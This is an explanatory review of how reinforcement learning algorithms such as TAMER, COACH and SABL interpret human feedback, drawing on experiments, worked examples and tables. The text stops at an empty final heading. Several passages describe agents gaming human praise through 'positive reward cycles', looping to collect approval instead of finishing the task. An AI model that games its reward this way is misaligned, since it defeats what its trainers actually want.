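# Human feedback to reinforcement learning agents read as numeric rewards, categories or policy labels: what the experiments show

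## Three ways to read a teacher's feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is usually a number that a programmer has built into the task, such as points gained for reaching a goal or lost for a crash. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person watches the agent act and sends signals such as "good" or "bad", which the agent uses alongside the programmed reward or instead of it. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, trace the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that people might teach a machine roughly as they teach a child. The best-known version today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique for tuning language models in which people typically compare two outputs and pick the better one.

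*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) distinguishes evaluative feedback, which describes how well an agent is doing, from instructive feedback, which specifies what it should do. A person's judgement of what an agent has just done is evaluative. Whoever writes the learning algorithm has to define what "good" means in that judgement, and researchers have defined it in several ways.

### A robot in a corner

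For example, a robot might move around a three-by-three board with a charging dock in the top right corner. Its state is its current square, and its actions are the moves to neighbouring squares. It loses 1 point for every move and gains 10 for reaching the dock, and these points are its reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing moves, often a probability for each move in each state.

Put the robot in the top left corner, where it can go right or down. If it goes right, it needs two moves to reach the dock and earns 10 − 2 = 8 points. If it goes down, the trip takes at least four moves and earns at most 6. These totals are Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward that the agent can expect after taking that action there, given how it behaves afterwards. When a move always leads to the same next square, the formula is

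Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γV(s′)

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the total the agent can expect from there on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts. For the robot γ is 1, so the sum for going right is −1 + 9 = 8.

Suppose the robot tosses a coin in this corner to choose between going right and going down, and takes a shortest route from everywhere else without passing through the corner again. It then earns 7 points on average from the corner. Going right earns 1 point more than that and going down earns 1 point less. This difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage of an action. It changes as the robot improves. Once the robot always goes right, its average from the corner is 8 and the advantage of going right is zero, although the move still earns 8 points.

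### One press of "good"

A person is watching. The robot moves right out of the corner, and the person presses "good" once.

Under the numeric reading, the press is a number, say +1, which the robot adds to its reward for the move or uses to predict what the person will give for the same move next time. Under the categorical reading, the press is one of a few messages (praise, punishment, silence), and the robot works out its meaning from this teacher's habits, such as whether the teacher praises correct moves or mostly punishes wrong ones. Under the policy-label reading, the press labels going right as the correct action in that corner, and the robot becomes more likely to choose it there.

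This three-way division comes from a survey by Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), *Human-Centered Reinforcement Learning*. Akalin and Loutfi (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, call the three approaches interactive shaping, learning from categorical feedback and learning from policy feedback. Each has a well-known algorithm: TAMER learns to predict the teacher's numeric rewards, SABL interprets presses and silences using a model of the teacher's habits, and Advise counts the labels for and against each action.

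The numeric reading has two very different versions. With γ = 0, the robot treats each press as a judgment of that one move. With γ near 1, it plans ahead to collect more presses. If each "good" for going right is worth 3 points, the robot can step right, step back left and repeat, losing 2 points and gaining 3 on each lap, without ever reaching the dock. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) cites such cycles as a reason to treat feedback as a comment on behaviour rather than as reward.

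The three readings overlap. An algorithm that counts labels also stores a number, and the categorical and policy-label readings are especially close, since both end in a belief about which action is correct. Najar and Chetouani sort methods by the stage of learning that the feedback alters (the reward, the value estimates, the policy or the final decision), which puts SABL and Advise in the same group, although SABL, unlike Advise, also interprets the teacher's silence. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) adds a possibility that does not fit neatly under any of Li and colleagues' headings. COACH, the algorithm in the 2017 paper, takes feedback as an estimate of the advantage, a number whose meaning depends on how well the agent currently behaves.

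### What the person presses and what the algorithm makes of it

The designer of the algorithm decides how to read the feedback, whatever its format and however the person sends it. The format is what the person is allowed to send. The formats Najar and Chetouani list include any value between −1 and 1, a choice of −1 or 1, praise alone ("Good!", "Bravo!"), and the words "correct" and "wrong". People can send these through buttons, speech, gestures or even recordings of brain activity.

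An algorithm can read feedback differently from the format in which the trainer gives it. Many designers turn "right" into +1 and "wrong" into −1 and feed the numbers into the reward. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) instead treats the two words as labels, without converting them to numbers. In the COACH paper, trainers send numbers, and the algorithm treats them as comments on the agent's behaviour. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) separates format from reading in a general framework, in which an interface first takes a measurement, for instance from a button or a slider, and a later step translates it into something that can update a model.

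A study that gives some people two buttons and others a ten-point scale, then passes both sets of answers to one algorithm, compares feedback formats. To compare readings, a study can record one set of presses and pass it to two algorithms. If the ten-point scale gives better results in the first kind of study, that does not show that the numeric reading is better. Surveys also blur this distinction. Akalin and Loutfi's example of policy feedback is a system in which the person tells the agent to increase or decrease its current action. The person is sending a correction rather than "good" or "bad", so any benefit could come from the extra information in the message.

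### How often teachers comment, and how often they are right

Griffith and colleagues use two numbers to describe a teacher. The feedback likelihood, L, is the probability that the teacher comments on an action. The feedback consistency, C, is the probability that a comment agrees with the correct judgement. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) explain that a teacher with a C of 1 is flawless, one with a C of 0.5 gives random feedback that carries no information, and one with a C of 0 is always wrong. An agent that knew C was 0 could learn as much from that teacher as from a flawless one.

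If the robot starts with an even chance that going right is correct, then by Bayes' rule one "good" from a teacher with C = 0.8 raises that to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. If C is 0.55, one "good" raises it only to 55%, and the robot needs seven more "good" presses than "bad" ones to reach 80%. Scarce feedback is therefore a different problem from unreliable feedback. A teacher with L = 0.1 and C = 1 comments on about ten moves in a hundred, and each comment is enough to establish whether the move was correct, whereas a teacher with L = 1 and C = 0.55 comments on all hundred and gets about 45 of them wrong.

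Both numbers simplify how real people give feedback. Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the right answer and that errors arise independently in transmission to the agent. Cederborg and colleagues also assume independent errors, but concede that a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again, in which case more presses will not correct the error. L also varies. According to Akalin and Loutfi, people comment less as learning goes on, out of boredom or fatigue, and they give more praise than punishment.

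### Why so many of the teachers are programs

A simulated teacher, or oracle, is a program that gives feedback in place of a person, usually from a known good policy. Experimenters can set it to be wrong exactly 45% of the time, which they couldn't ask of a volunteer. Griffith and colleagues labelled the best action in every state of two small video games by hand, and their program then gave those labels at whatever L and C they chose. The program also made it practical to run many games. Each of their learning curves averages 500 runs of 300 games, or 150,000 games, which is more than anyone would sit through. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same reasons for robotics, where trials with real users are slow and expensive, while simulated ones are repeatable and scale up easily.

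Teegavarapu and colleagues studied a different kind of feedback, in which a person takes over the controls from a robot. Some simulated teachers step in when a single action is bad enough, but the eight participants who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks stepped in when it had stopped making progress for a while. The researchers then ranked six learning algorithms by their success with real users. A simulated teacher that reacts to stalled progress reproduced the ranking exactly, and one that reacts to single bad actions agreed less well. The exact match probably overstates how well the first teacher predicts results with real users, because the ranking covered only six algorithms and the researchers had tuned that teacher on human data. Still, the choice of simulated teacher can evidently change which algorithm looks best.

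The mismatch sometimes does little harm. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips of an agent's behaviour. Unlike the simulated ratings, their ratings often differed for clips that had earned similar programmed reward. Yet agents trained on the human ratings performed only slightly differently from those trained on the simulated ones.

Simulated teachers pose a more awkward problem for comparing readings, because each has a reading built into it. A program that issues "right" and "wrong" with a fixed C behaves just as the policy-label reading assumes, which gives an algorithm that uses this reading an advantage. Zhang and colleagues point to simulations in which whether an algorithm settled on a good policy depended critically on whether the feedback matched the algorithm's assumption about it. Beating other algorithms with a simulated teacher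 therefore shows that an algorithm works well with one kind of teacher, but whether people teach that way has to be tested separately.

### Better at what?

"Better learning" can mean that the agent reaches a given standard sooner, collects more reward during training, ends up with a better policy, or needs less effort from the person. These measures can rank two agents differently. For example, two robots might start every game in the top left corner. One wanders for the first 50 games, scoring 0 in each, then finds the direct route and scores 8 every time. The other takes the detour from the first game and always scores 6. After 100 games the detour robot is ahead on total reward, by 600 to 400. After 300 games it is behind, by 1,800 to 2,000. The detour robot reaches any standard up to 6 points sooner, but the other ends up with the better policy, and which one has collected more reward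 depends on how many games the experimenter counts.

Griffith and colleagues measure the reward accumulated over 300 games relative to an agent that learns without a teacher. Cederborg and colleagues average the score over 1,000 games because on their boards the underlying learning algorithm always finds an optimal policy eventually, so comparing final performance would produce a tie. This average can show that feedback speeds up learning, but not that it leads to a better policy than the agent would have found alone.

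Other studies hold the person's contribution fixed and measure how well the agent learns from it. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, fixes the number of questions put to a simulated teacher and divides the agent's total reward by that of an agent trained on the true reward. A score of 1 means the agent did as well with the teacher's answers as with the true reward. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) fixes the time instead, giving expert users 21 minutes with each of two tools for comparing behaviours. Agents trained with the new tool earned an average reward of 1043, against 648 with standard pairwise comparison, and the new tool did better in seven of ten sessions. Fixing the time is not equivalent to fixing the number of questions, since a tool that lets people answer faster can do better in the same time even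 if each answer is no more informative.

Neither measure covers how teaching feels to the person teaching. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* reports scores from the NASA TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, but many studies have nothing comparable. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) criticises testing algorithms on simulated feedback and judging them by how fast the agent learns, because this ignores the teacher's frustration. Experimenters can count presses with a simulated teacher, but they need human teachers to measure frustration.

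## TAMER and feedback read as a number

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, is the best-known algorithm that reads feedback as a number. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) describe it as a way for people who cannot program to train an agent with two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. The agent ignores any programmed reward. It learns to predict the person's feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction.

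### From a key press to a changed policy

Each press counts as +1 or −1, and several quick presses add up to a stronger signal. By the time the person presses, the agent may already be doing something else. In one of Knox and Stone's tasks, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and they assume that nobody can react in under 200 milliseconds. TAMER therefore divides the credit for each press among the agent's recent actions. The designer chooses a probability distribution for the person's delay. Each action's share of the credit, c, is the probability that the person was responding to that action, and the shares add up to 1.

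The agent then updates its model of the person. In the simplest model, each action in each state has one weight, w, which is the feedback the agent predicts for it. (In practice the weights usually belong to features that many states share, so that praise in one state carries over to similar ones.) For a press of value h, the update is

error = h − Σ cᵢwᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × error × cᵢ

where α, the step size, controls how far one press can move the model.

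Suppose the robot on the three-by-three board acts every 0.3 seconds, α is 0.2 and all the weights start at 0. The robot moves right out of the top left corner, then down from the top middle square, missing the dock. Just as the second move ends, the person presses "good", meaning the first move. If all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds are equally likely, the move right gets 75% of the credit. The move down gets the other 25%, since most of it happened too recently for the person to have reacted. The predicted feedback was 0, so the error is 1. The weight for going right rises to 0.2 × 1 × 0.75 = 0.15, and the weight for going down rises to 0.05.

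In the next game the robot goes right again, as the person wanted. It also goes down again, because 0.05 is higher than the 0 for moving right into the dock. This time the person presses "bad". Based on the timing, the move down gets 75% of the credit and the robot's following move gets 25%. The prediction was 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375, so the error is −1.0375 and the weight for going down falls to about −0.11. The robot will now try a different move from that square. A TAMER agent always takes the action with the highest prediction, so it explores when punishment pushes bad actions below untried ones. Knox and Stone found that this produced enough exploration in both of their tasks.

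The 2009 version of TAMER does not update its model when the person gives no feedback, because they may have stopped paying attention. In later experiments, Knox and Stone updated the model after every step, so an action that received no feedback counted as a 0.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained them on mountain car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to get up one of them. The Tetris agents were clearing about 66 lines a game by their third game. One algorithm that learned from the game's own score cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Others cleared hundreds of thousands, but only after 3,000 games or more. On mountain car, TAMER agents did better than a well-tuned conventional learner for about five episodes (attempts at the task) before it caught up. People could evidently train a decent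 agent very quickly, but an agent learning alone could match or overtake it given enough time.

More feedback does not necessarily produce a better agent. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) had 51 people train Tetris agents. Some trainers saw a graph of the agent's past scores and some saw a graph of how uncertain the agent was about its moves. Both graphs led people to train for longer and give more feedback, and the uncertainty graph drew the most. But agents performed better than usual with the score graph and worse than usual with the uncertainty graph. The researchers attribute this to people trying to improve whichever measure they can see.

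TAMER also depends on the trainer's standards staying fairly stable. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers would expect more as the agent improved, so they chose a learning method that could follow a changing target. In the later COACH experiments, however, a robot trained with TAMER still unlearned behaviour.

### What happens when an agent adds up future praise

TAMER sets the discount factor γ to 0, so it does not try to collect future feedback. Knox and Stone reason that a person who praises a move has already considered where it leads. The feedback is then closer to a Q-value than to a reward, and adding up future feedback would count the same consequences repeatedly.

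When an agent looks only one step ahead, the person has to teach it what to do in every situation, and cannot simply praise it for reaching the goal and let it work out the route. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) therefore tested whether agents could use a higher γ. They noticed that earlier projects with human trainers had mostly used values between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas values below 0.9 are rare with programmed rewards.

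The obstacle is that people praise a lot. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in earlier experiments, 45 gave more praise than punishment and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave mostly praise. If an agent can walk in a circle that earns an average of 0.5 per step, circling forever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) in total: 0.5 when γ is 0, about 1.7 when γ is 0.7, and 50 when γ is 0.99. When γ is 1, the total has no limit. Reaching the goal ends the episode and the praise, so an agent with a high γ may do best by never getting there. This is the positive reward cycle from the robot example, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit.

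They first tested this on recorded feedback, giving each of 19 mountain car trainers' models, unchanged, to learning agents with values of γ from 0 to 1. With γ at 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ at 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents collected more predicted praise as they got worse at the task. The trainers' presses were identical in every condition, so only the agents' reading of them varied. But the trainers had originally been teaching agents with a γ of 0, and might have pressed differently if they had been watching an agent that planned ahead.

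In the next experiment, Knox and Stone recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to teach a simulated robot to find water in a 30-square maze. The shortest route took 19 moves. Each person trained an agent with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and the analysis covered 42 people, with 7 to 10 per group. The agent recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per move, which made it very good at maximising the praise it expected. Poor planning was therefore unlikely to be the reason if it failed to find the water.

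Success fell as γ rose. Agents with a γ of 0 reached the water all five times significantly more often than agents with a γ of 0.9 or 1, but not significantly more often than agents with a γ of 0.7. In each group, the agents that never reached the water had received more praise relative to punishment than those that did. Some people tried to adapt, and most trainers gave more punishment than praise when γ was 0.99 or 1. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one circuit that an agent with a γ of 1 would have repeated forever.

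Knox and Stone then made the task continuing instead of episodic. When the agent reached the water, it went straight back to the start, and praise in later rounds counted towards its total. Reaching the water no longer cut off the praise, so a generous trainer did less damage. If a trainer adds a constant b to the feedback for every step of an endless task, every policy gains the same b/(1 − γ), and the ranking of policies does not change. In an episodic task, a positive b favours policies that take longer to finish.

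With 107 people in the analysis, agents did about equally well for every γ below 1, and those with a γ of 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. The 19 successful agents with a γ of 0.99 had also learned more than a route. When Knox and Stone started them from ten different squares off the best path, 18 reached the water from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 found a way round, while none of the successful agents with a γ below 0.9 did.

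This success depended on a maze small enough for the agent to keep every value up to date. In another experiment, some agents updated mainly the squares near their current position, as most algorithms must in large tasks. The median agent in this group took 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for agents that updated every square. The agents with local updates kept returning to squares they had visited, because those squares had collected praise and looked better than unexplored ones. Knox and Stone also ran an experiment with a pit in the maze, and in the episodic version the agents with local updates did better than those that updated every square. They suspect that the agents with local updates were worse at finding the circuits. For practical applications they recommend considering only immediate feedback, and they leave planning ahead with human praise as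 a research problem.

### Combining a person's judgement with programmed reward

When a task already has a programmed reward, ignoring it wastes information. TAMER agents learn faster at first than agents trained on programmed reward, but they often level off early and can end up performing worse. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) tested eight ways to combine human feedback with programmed reward.

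In each test, a person had already trained a TAMER agent, producing a fixed model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the person's feedback for action a in state s. A second agent then learned mountain car from the programmed reward of −1 per step, using the standard algorithm SARSA(λ) aided by Ĥ. Knox and Stone used one model from a typical trainer and one from the best of the 19, and averaged at least 30 runs of 500 episodes for each method. The table gives the results when Q-values started low. In the formulas, β sets how strongly Ĥ influences the agent.

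| Method | What it does with Ĥ | Result on mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds β × Ĥ(s, a) to the reward | Better than SARSA(λ) alone |
| Extra input | Feeds Ĥ(s, a) into the model that estimates Q-values | Worse than SARSA(λ) alone |
| Head start | Trains the initial Q-values to match Ĥ | Small improvement |
| Q augmentation | Adds β × Ĥ(s, a) to Q-values for both choosing and learning | Better than SARSA(λ) alone |
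| Extra action | Adds "do what TAMER would do" to the list of actions | Helped with the best trainer's model, hurt with the typical one |
| Action biasing | Adds β × Ĥ(s, a) to Q-values only when choosing | Highest total reward |
| Control sharing | Takes TAMER's preferred action with probability β | Second-highest total reward |
| State-based shaping | Gives a bonus for moving to states where the best predicted feedback is higher | Little effect |

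The starting values mattered because of how SARSA(λ) explores. If all Q-values start too high, they can only fall, and they fall first for the actions the agent tries. An agent that follows the person's preferences will therefore soon rate the preferred actions below the ones the person advised against. With low starting values, the Q-values of good actions rise when the agent tries them.

Suppose the robot is in its corner early in training, and its Q-values are still poor, at 3 for going right and 3.5 for going down. The model of the person's feedback predicts 0.8 for right and −0.4 for down, and β is 1. With action biasing, the robot compares 3.8 with 3.1 and goes right. It then updates its Q-value using only the move's actual reward of −1, so the person influences which move it tries but not what it learns from that move. With control sharing and β at 0.3, the robot follows the person's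 preference on 30% of moves and its own Q-values on the rest.

With reward shaping, the robot still compares 3 with 3.5 and goes down. It records a reward of −1.4 instead of −1, and the person's opinion affects its choice only after enough such updates have changed the Q-values, which by then mix points and approval. A large β can also bring back the positive reward cycle. Knox and Stone limited this by multiplying β by 0.98 after each episode, which leaves about 13% of its original value after 100 episodes.

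State-based shaping, which uses Ĥ to judge how good it is to be in a state and discards the comparison between actions, barely helped. Knox and Stone infer that the trainers' feedback was mostly about which action was better in a given state. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use judgements about states.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested the four successful methods on mountain car and on cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Action biasing and control sharing did best on both tasks and were less sensitive to the choice of β. Reward shaping made no significant difference on cart pole even at its best setting. Q augmentation, which affects both action choice and the learning of Q-values, came in between. Knox and Stone conclude that human feedback helps most when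 it directly affects the choice of action without changing how Q-values are learned.

The pattern is consistent and the mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes from very few teachers. The mountain car tests used two people's models, and the cart pole tests used one model that an author had trained. Knox and Stone also tested action biasing and control sharing with live feedback during learning, making the trainer's influence stronger in situations where the trainer had recently given feedback and letting it fade elsewhere. Both methods again did better than SARSA(λ) alone. However, one author was the only trainer, and each condition had three runs, too few to establish statistical significance. Griffith and colleagues later compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping in simulation.

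### Deep networks and more teachers

The original TAMER needed a programmer to describe each state with a small set of features. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced TAMER's linear model with a neural network that takes the pixels of a video game as input. They first used random play, without human feedback, to train part of the network to compress two game screens into 100 numbers. Only the smaller part that predicts the person's feedback then had to learn during teaching. The agent also stored each key press and learned from it repeatedly, because people gave feedback only about once every 25 time steps.

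Nine people each trained an agent to play Atari Bowling for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. All nine agents learned to play, and six ended up better than their own trainers. On average the agents passed the trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Two deep reinforcement learning algorithms that used only the game score learned nothing useful in that time, and neither did the original TAMER with five trainers. The original TAMER interprets the presses in the same way as the newer agents, so their advantage over it shows the benefit of a better model rather than a better interpretation of feedback. Bowling suits human teaching unusually well because the score arrives long after the moves that earned it, while a person can comment on the moves straight away.

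Nine trainers was a fairly large group for this field. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, point out that most studies of live human feedback had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers. Their own study had 50 participants, who had no prior training in the tasks or algorithms. *CREW* (2024) also recruited 50 people, each of whom spent 30 minutes guiding agents through three tasks. Its algorithm was a version of Deep TAMER for tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as choosing any point on a map. One network predicts the person's feedback, and another learns to produce the action with the highest predicted feedback.

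GUIDE differs from TAMER in how people give feedback and how the algorithm uses it. People give a continuous rating by hovering a mouse over a window. The algorithm shifts the ratings by a fixed delay, adds them to the programmed reward and maximises the total over time. This is reward shaping, which did worse than action biasing in Knox and Stone's tests. Meanwhile, a second network learns to imitate the person's ratings, and it provides them when the person stops.

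The participants taught agents to bowl, to find treasure in a maze and to catch an opponent at hide-and-seek. Ten minutes of feedback raised the success rate by up to 30% compared with the same kind of learner without a person. So reward shaping can work with feedback from ordinary people, at least in these tasks, where the programmed reward offers little guidance along the way and maze episodes last at most 15 seconds. GUIDE's comparison with Deep TAMER cannot show which reading of feedback is better, because the Deep TAMER agents received occasional positive or negative signals and no programmed reward. Any advantage for GUIDE could come from the richer ratings or the extra reward.

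*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) is a more direct test because it keeps GUIDE's live ratings but changes how the algorithm uses them. GUIDE's imitation network learns to reproduce each rating as a number, which is a problem if someone's standards drift and a rating of 0.5 means "good" at the start of a session but "mediocre" ten minutes later. Pref-GUIDE compares only ratings from within a short moving window, treats nearly equal ones as ties, and trains its reward model on which behaviour the person rated higher.

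Pref-GUIDE did better than GUIDE in three visual tasks when the feedback was of high quality, which suggests that people's relative judgements over a short period are more dependable than the numbers they give. When the feedback was noisy, Pref-GUIDE needed a further step that combines many people's reward models by voting. That version outperformed both GUIDE and a detailed reward function designed by experts. Some of its robustness must come from pooling, though, since one person's mistakes have less effect on an agent that learns from a whole group.

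## SABL and feedback read as a category

An agent that turns a trainer's feedback into numbers also needs a rule for silence. TAMER at first skipped it and later counted it as 0. *Learning Something from Nothing*, by Loftin, Peng and colleagues, points out that 0 is ambiguous. It is better than −1, so perhaps the agent should keep doing what it did, but it is worse than +1, so perhaps it should try something else. The right choice depends on the trainer. Many dog trainers give a treat when the dog is right and do nothing when it is wrong, so their silence means the dog was wrong, whereas silence from a trainer who only ever scolds means it was right.

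In 2014, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues presented SABL, short for strategy-aware Bayesian learning, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. SABL interprets each message, including silence, based on the trainer's strategy, meaning when the trainer tends to respond or stay silent. A balanced trainer usually praises correct actions and punishes incorrect ones. A reward-focused trainer praises correct actions and ignores incorrect ones, while a punishment-focused trainer punishes incorrect actions and ignores correct ones. An inactive trainer rarely responds.

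### What silence is worth

The model assumes that the trainer has a target policy in mind, with one correct action in each state. After each action, the trainer decides whether it was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If the action seemed correct, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise praises it. If it seemed incorrect, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it. The chance of each message is then:

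| Message | If the action was correct | If the action was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

SABL starts by giving every action in a state the same probability of being the correct one. After each message, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each action's probability by the chance of that message if that action were correct, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The agent takes whichever action is currently most probable.

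Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, take turns training the robot on the three-by-three board, and both misjudge 5% of moves. Ann is reward-focused (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9) and Ben is punishment-focused (μ⁺ = 0.9, μ⁻ = 0.1). The robot goes right out of its corner and gets no response. The probability that Ann stays silent is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14 if going right is correct, and 0.86 if it is incorrect. The robot started with a 50% estimate that right was correct, so Ann's silence lowers the estimate to 14%, while silence from Ben would raise it to 86%. After a second silence, the estimates are 3% for Ann and 97% for Ben.

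An explicit "bad" from either of them would have lowered the probability to 5%, so Ann's silence is almost as informative as a punishment. Her silence is less useful when the robot has more actions to choose from. If the robot had four possible moves, Ann's silence would cut the probability of the one it tried from 25% to 5% but leave the other three tied at 32% each. Ben's silence would raise the probability of the move it tried to 67%.

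SABL interprets praise and punishment the same way from every trainer, because the μ terms cancel when it compares how likely the feedback is after a correct action and after an incorrect one. A "good" from either Ann or Ben raises the probability that an action is correct from 50% to 95%, exactly as a policy label with a consistency of 0.95 would. SABL therefore differs from a policy-label method only in how it treats silence. That difference disappears if μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, because silence is then equally likely after correct and incorrect actions.

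SABL also ignores how many times a trainer presses after an action. It counts only the last press, so trainers can correct a mistake. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, argue that repeated presses may reflect frustration rather than how good the action was.

### Learning the trainer's habits

SABL needs values for μ⁺ and μ⁻ before training starts, and the wrong values can be worse than none. If the robot wrongly assumes that Ann is punishment-focused, it will take her silence after every mistake as approval. A second algorithm, I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring"), works out the trainer's strategy during training.

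The robot soon learns from explicit presses which action is correct in some states. Suppose Ann has repeatedly praised going right in the corner and has usually pressed nothing when the robot went down there. The robot can conclude that she tends to be silent about mistakes, and can use this to interpret her silence in squares where she has hardly pressed anything.

I-SABL does this with expectation maximisation, a standard method that alternates between two estimates. It starts with a guess at the target policy and treats every combination of μ⁺ and μ⁻ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It then weights each combination by how well it explains the whole history of feedback, given that guess. Using those weights, it picks a new best action for each state, the one with the highest value of

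α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences

where the counts are for that action in that state. It repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. Leaving out a factor common to both, α is ln((1 − ε)/ε), and β is the weighted average of

ln[((1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻) / (εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻)]

The fraction compares the chance of silence after a correct action with the chance after an incorrect one, so β is negative for Ann and positive for Ben. If the robot were certain of Ann's strategy, α would be 2.94 and β would be −1.82, and each silence would count as about 0.6 of a punishment. The categorical reading therefore also produces a numerical score, but the agent learns the value of silence from the trainer's behaviour instead of having a programmer fix it at 0.

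### Training a dog to chase rats

Loftin and colleagues tested the algorithms in two online studies with volunteers from a university game design class, a computer science mailing list and two online dog-training communities. Participants trained a cartoon dog to protect a cornfield. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. Participants could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and they ended the session when it seemed to have learned the task or to be unable to learn it. The algorithms had no information about which points were on the same side, so the dog had to learn the correct direction for each of the 12 separately.

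The first study compared SABL with two numeric learners, M₋₀ and M₊₀. Both counted praise as +1 and punishment as −1, and chose the action with the highest average. M₋₀ ignored silence, as the original TAMER did, while M₊₀ counted it as 0, like COBOT, an earlier program that learned from users of an online chat room. Each session used a different algorithm. Of the 126 participants, 71 finished training at least one dog.

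SABL learned the correct direction for all 12 points in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for M₋₀ and 19% for M₊₀. It also took significantly fewer steps to get 75% and 100% of the points right, and people ended their sessions with it sooner. The algorithms did not differ significantly in how quickly they got half the points right.

This large difference cannot come from interpreting silence, because Loftin and colleagues set both μ⁺ and μ⁻ to 0.1 for SABL, so it ignored silence just as M₋₀ did. A more likely explanation is that SABL accumulates evidence while the numeric learners average it. If a trainer punishes the correct action once by mistake and an incorrect action three times on purpose, both actions average −1 and the numeric learner rates them equally. SABL treats the three punishments as much stronger evidence than the one. SABL also used only the last press after each action,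 whereas the numeric learners added up all the presses. The study did not test these two differences separately.

The second study did test the interpretation of silence by comparing I-SABL with the same version of SABL. Of 43 participants, 26 finished training at least one dog, and only four had no experience of training real dogs. I-SABL learned all 12 points in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. I-SABL also took significantly fewer steps to get everything right, although the two were about equally quick to get 50% or 75% right. Loftin and colleagues expected this pattern because I-SABL needs a fair amount of explicit feedback before it can infer what silence means.

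The second study did not include the numeric learners. Comparing I-SABL's 50% success rate in that study with their 17% and 19% in the first would be misleading, because SABL's rate fell from 53% to 23% between the two. Loftin and colleagues attribute the fall to the larger share of dog trainers in the second study, who tended to be reward-focused and so gave SABL less explicit feedback to learn from.

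### How many people use silence this way

The researchers classified a session as reward-focused if the trainer responded to more than half of the dog's correct actions and fewer than half of its incorrect ones. They defined the other strategies in the same way. Of 227 sessions in the two volunteer studies, 125 (55%) were reward-focused, 93 (41%) balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive. In the first study, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to be reward-focused.

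The pattern was very different in three further studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which did not deliberately recruit dog trainers. Of 519 sessions, 446 (86%) were balanced and only 59 (11%) were reward-focused. These counts exclude sessions in which the agent got less than half the task right. The workers earned a bonus if their agent reached 90% accuracy, which may have encouraged them to respond to everything. A balanced trainer's silence can still be informative, because the category includes someone who responds to 95% of correct actions and 60% of incorrect ones. But I-SABL's advantage over SABL would probably be smaller with workers like these than with dog trainers.

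People used much the same strategies whether the agent looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. When the dog cried out after each punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% without the cry, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant.

People also made mistakes, as the model assumes. About 8.5% of explicit responses were wrong in the volunteer studies, and 3.4% in the first Mechanical Turk study. One participant reported mixing up the buttons, and another had trouble with the timing. Unlike TAMER, SABL doesn't divide credit among recent actions, so a late press counts as feedback on the agent's most recent action.

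### Simulated trainers

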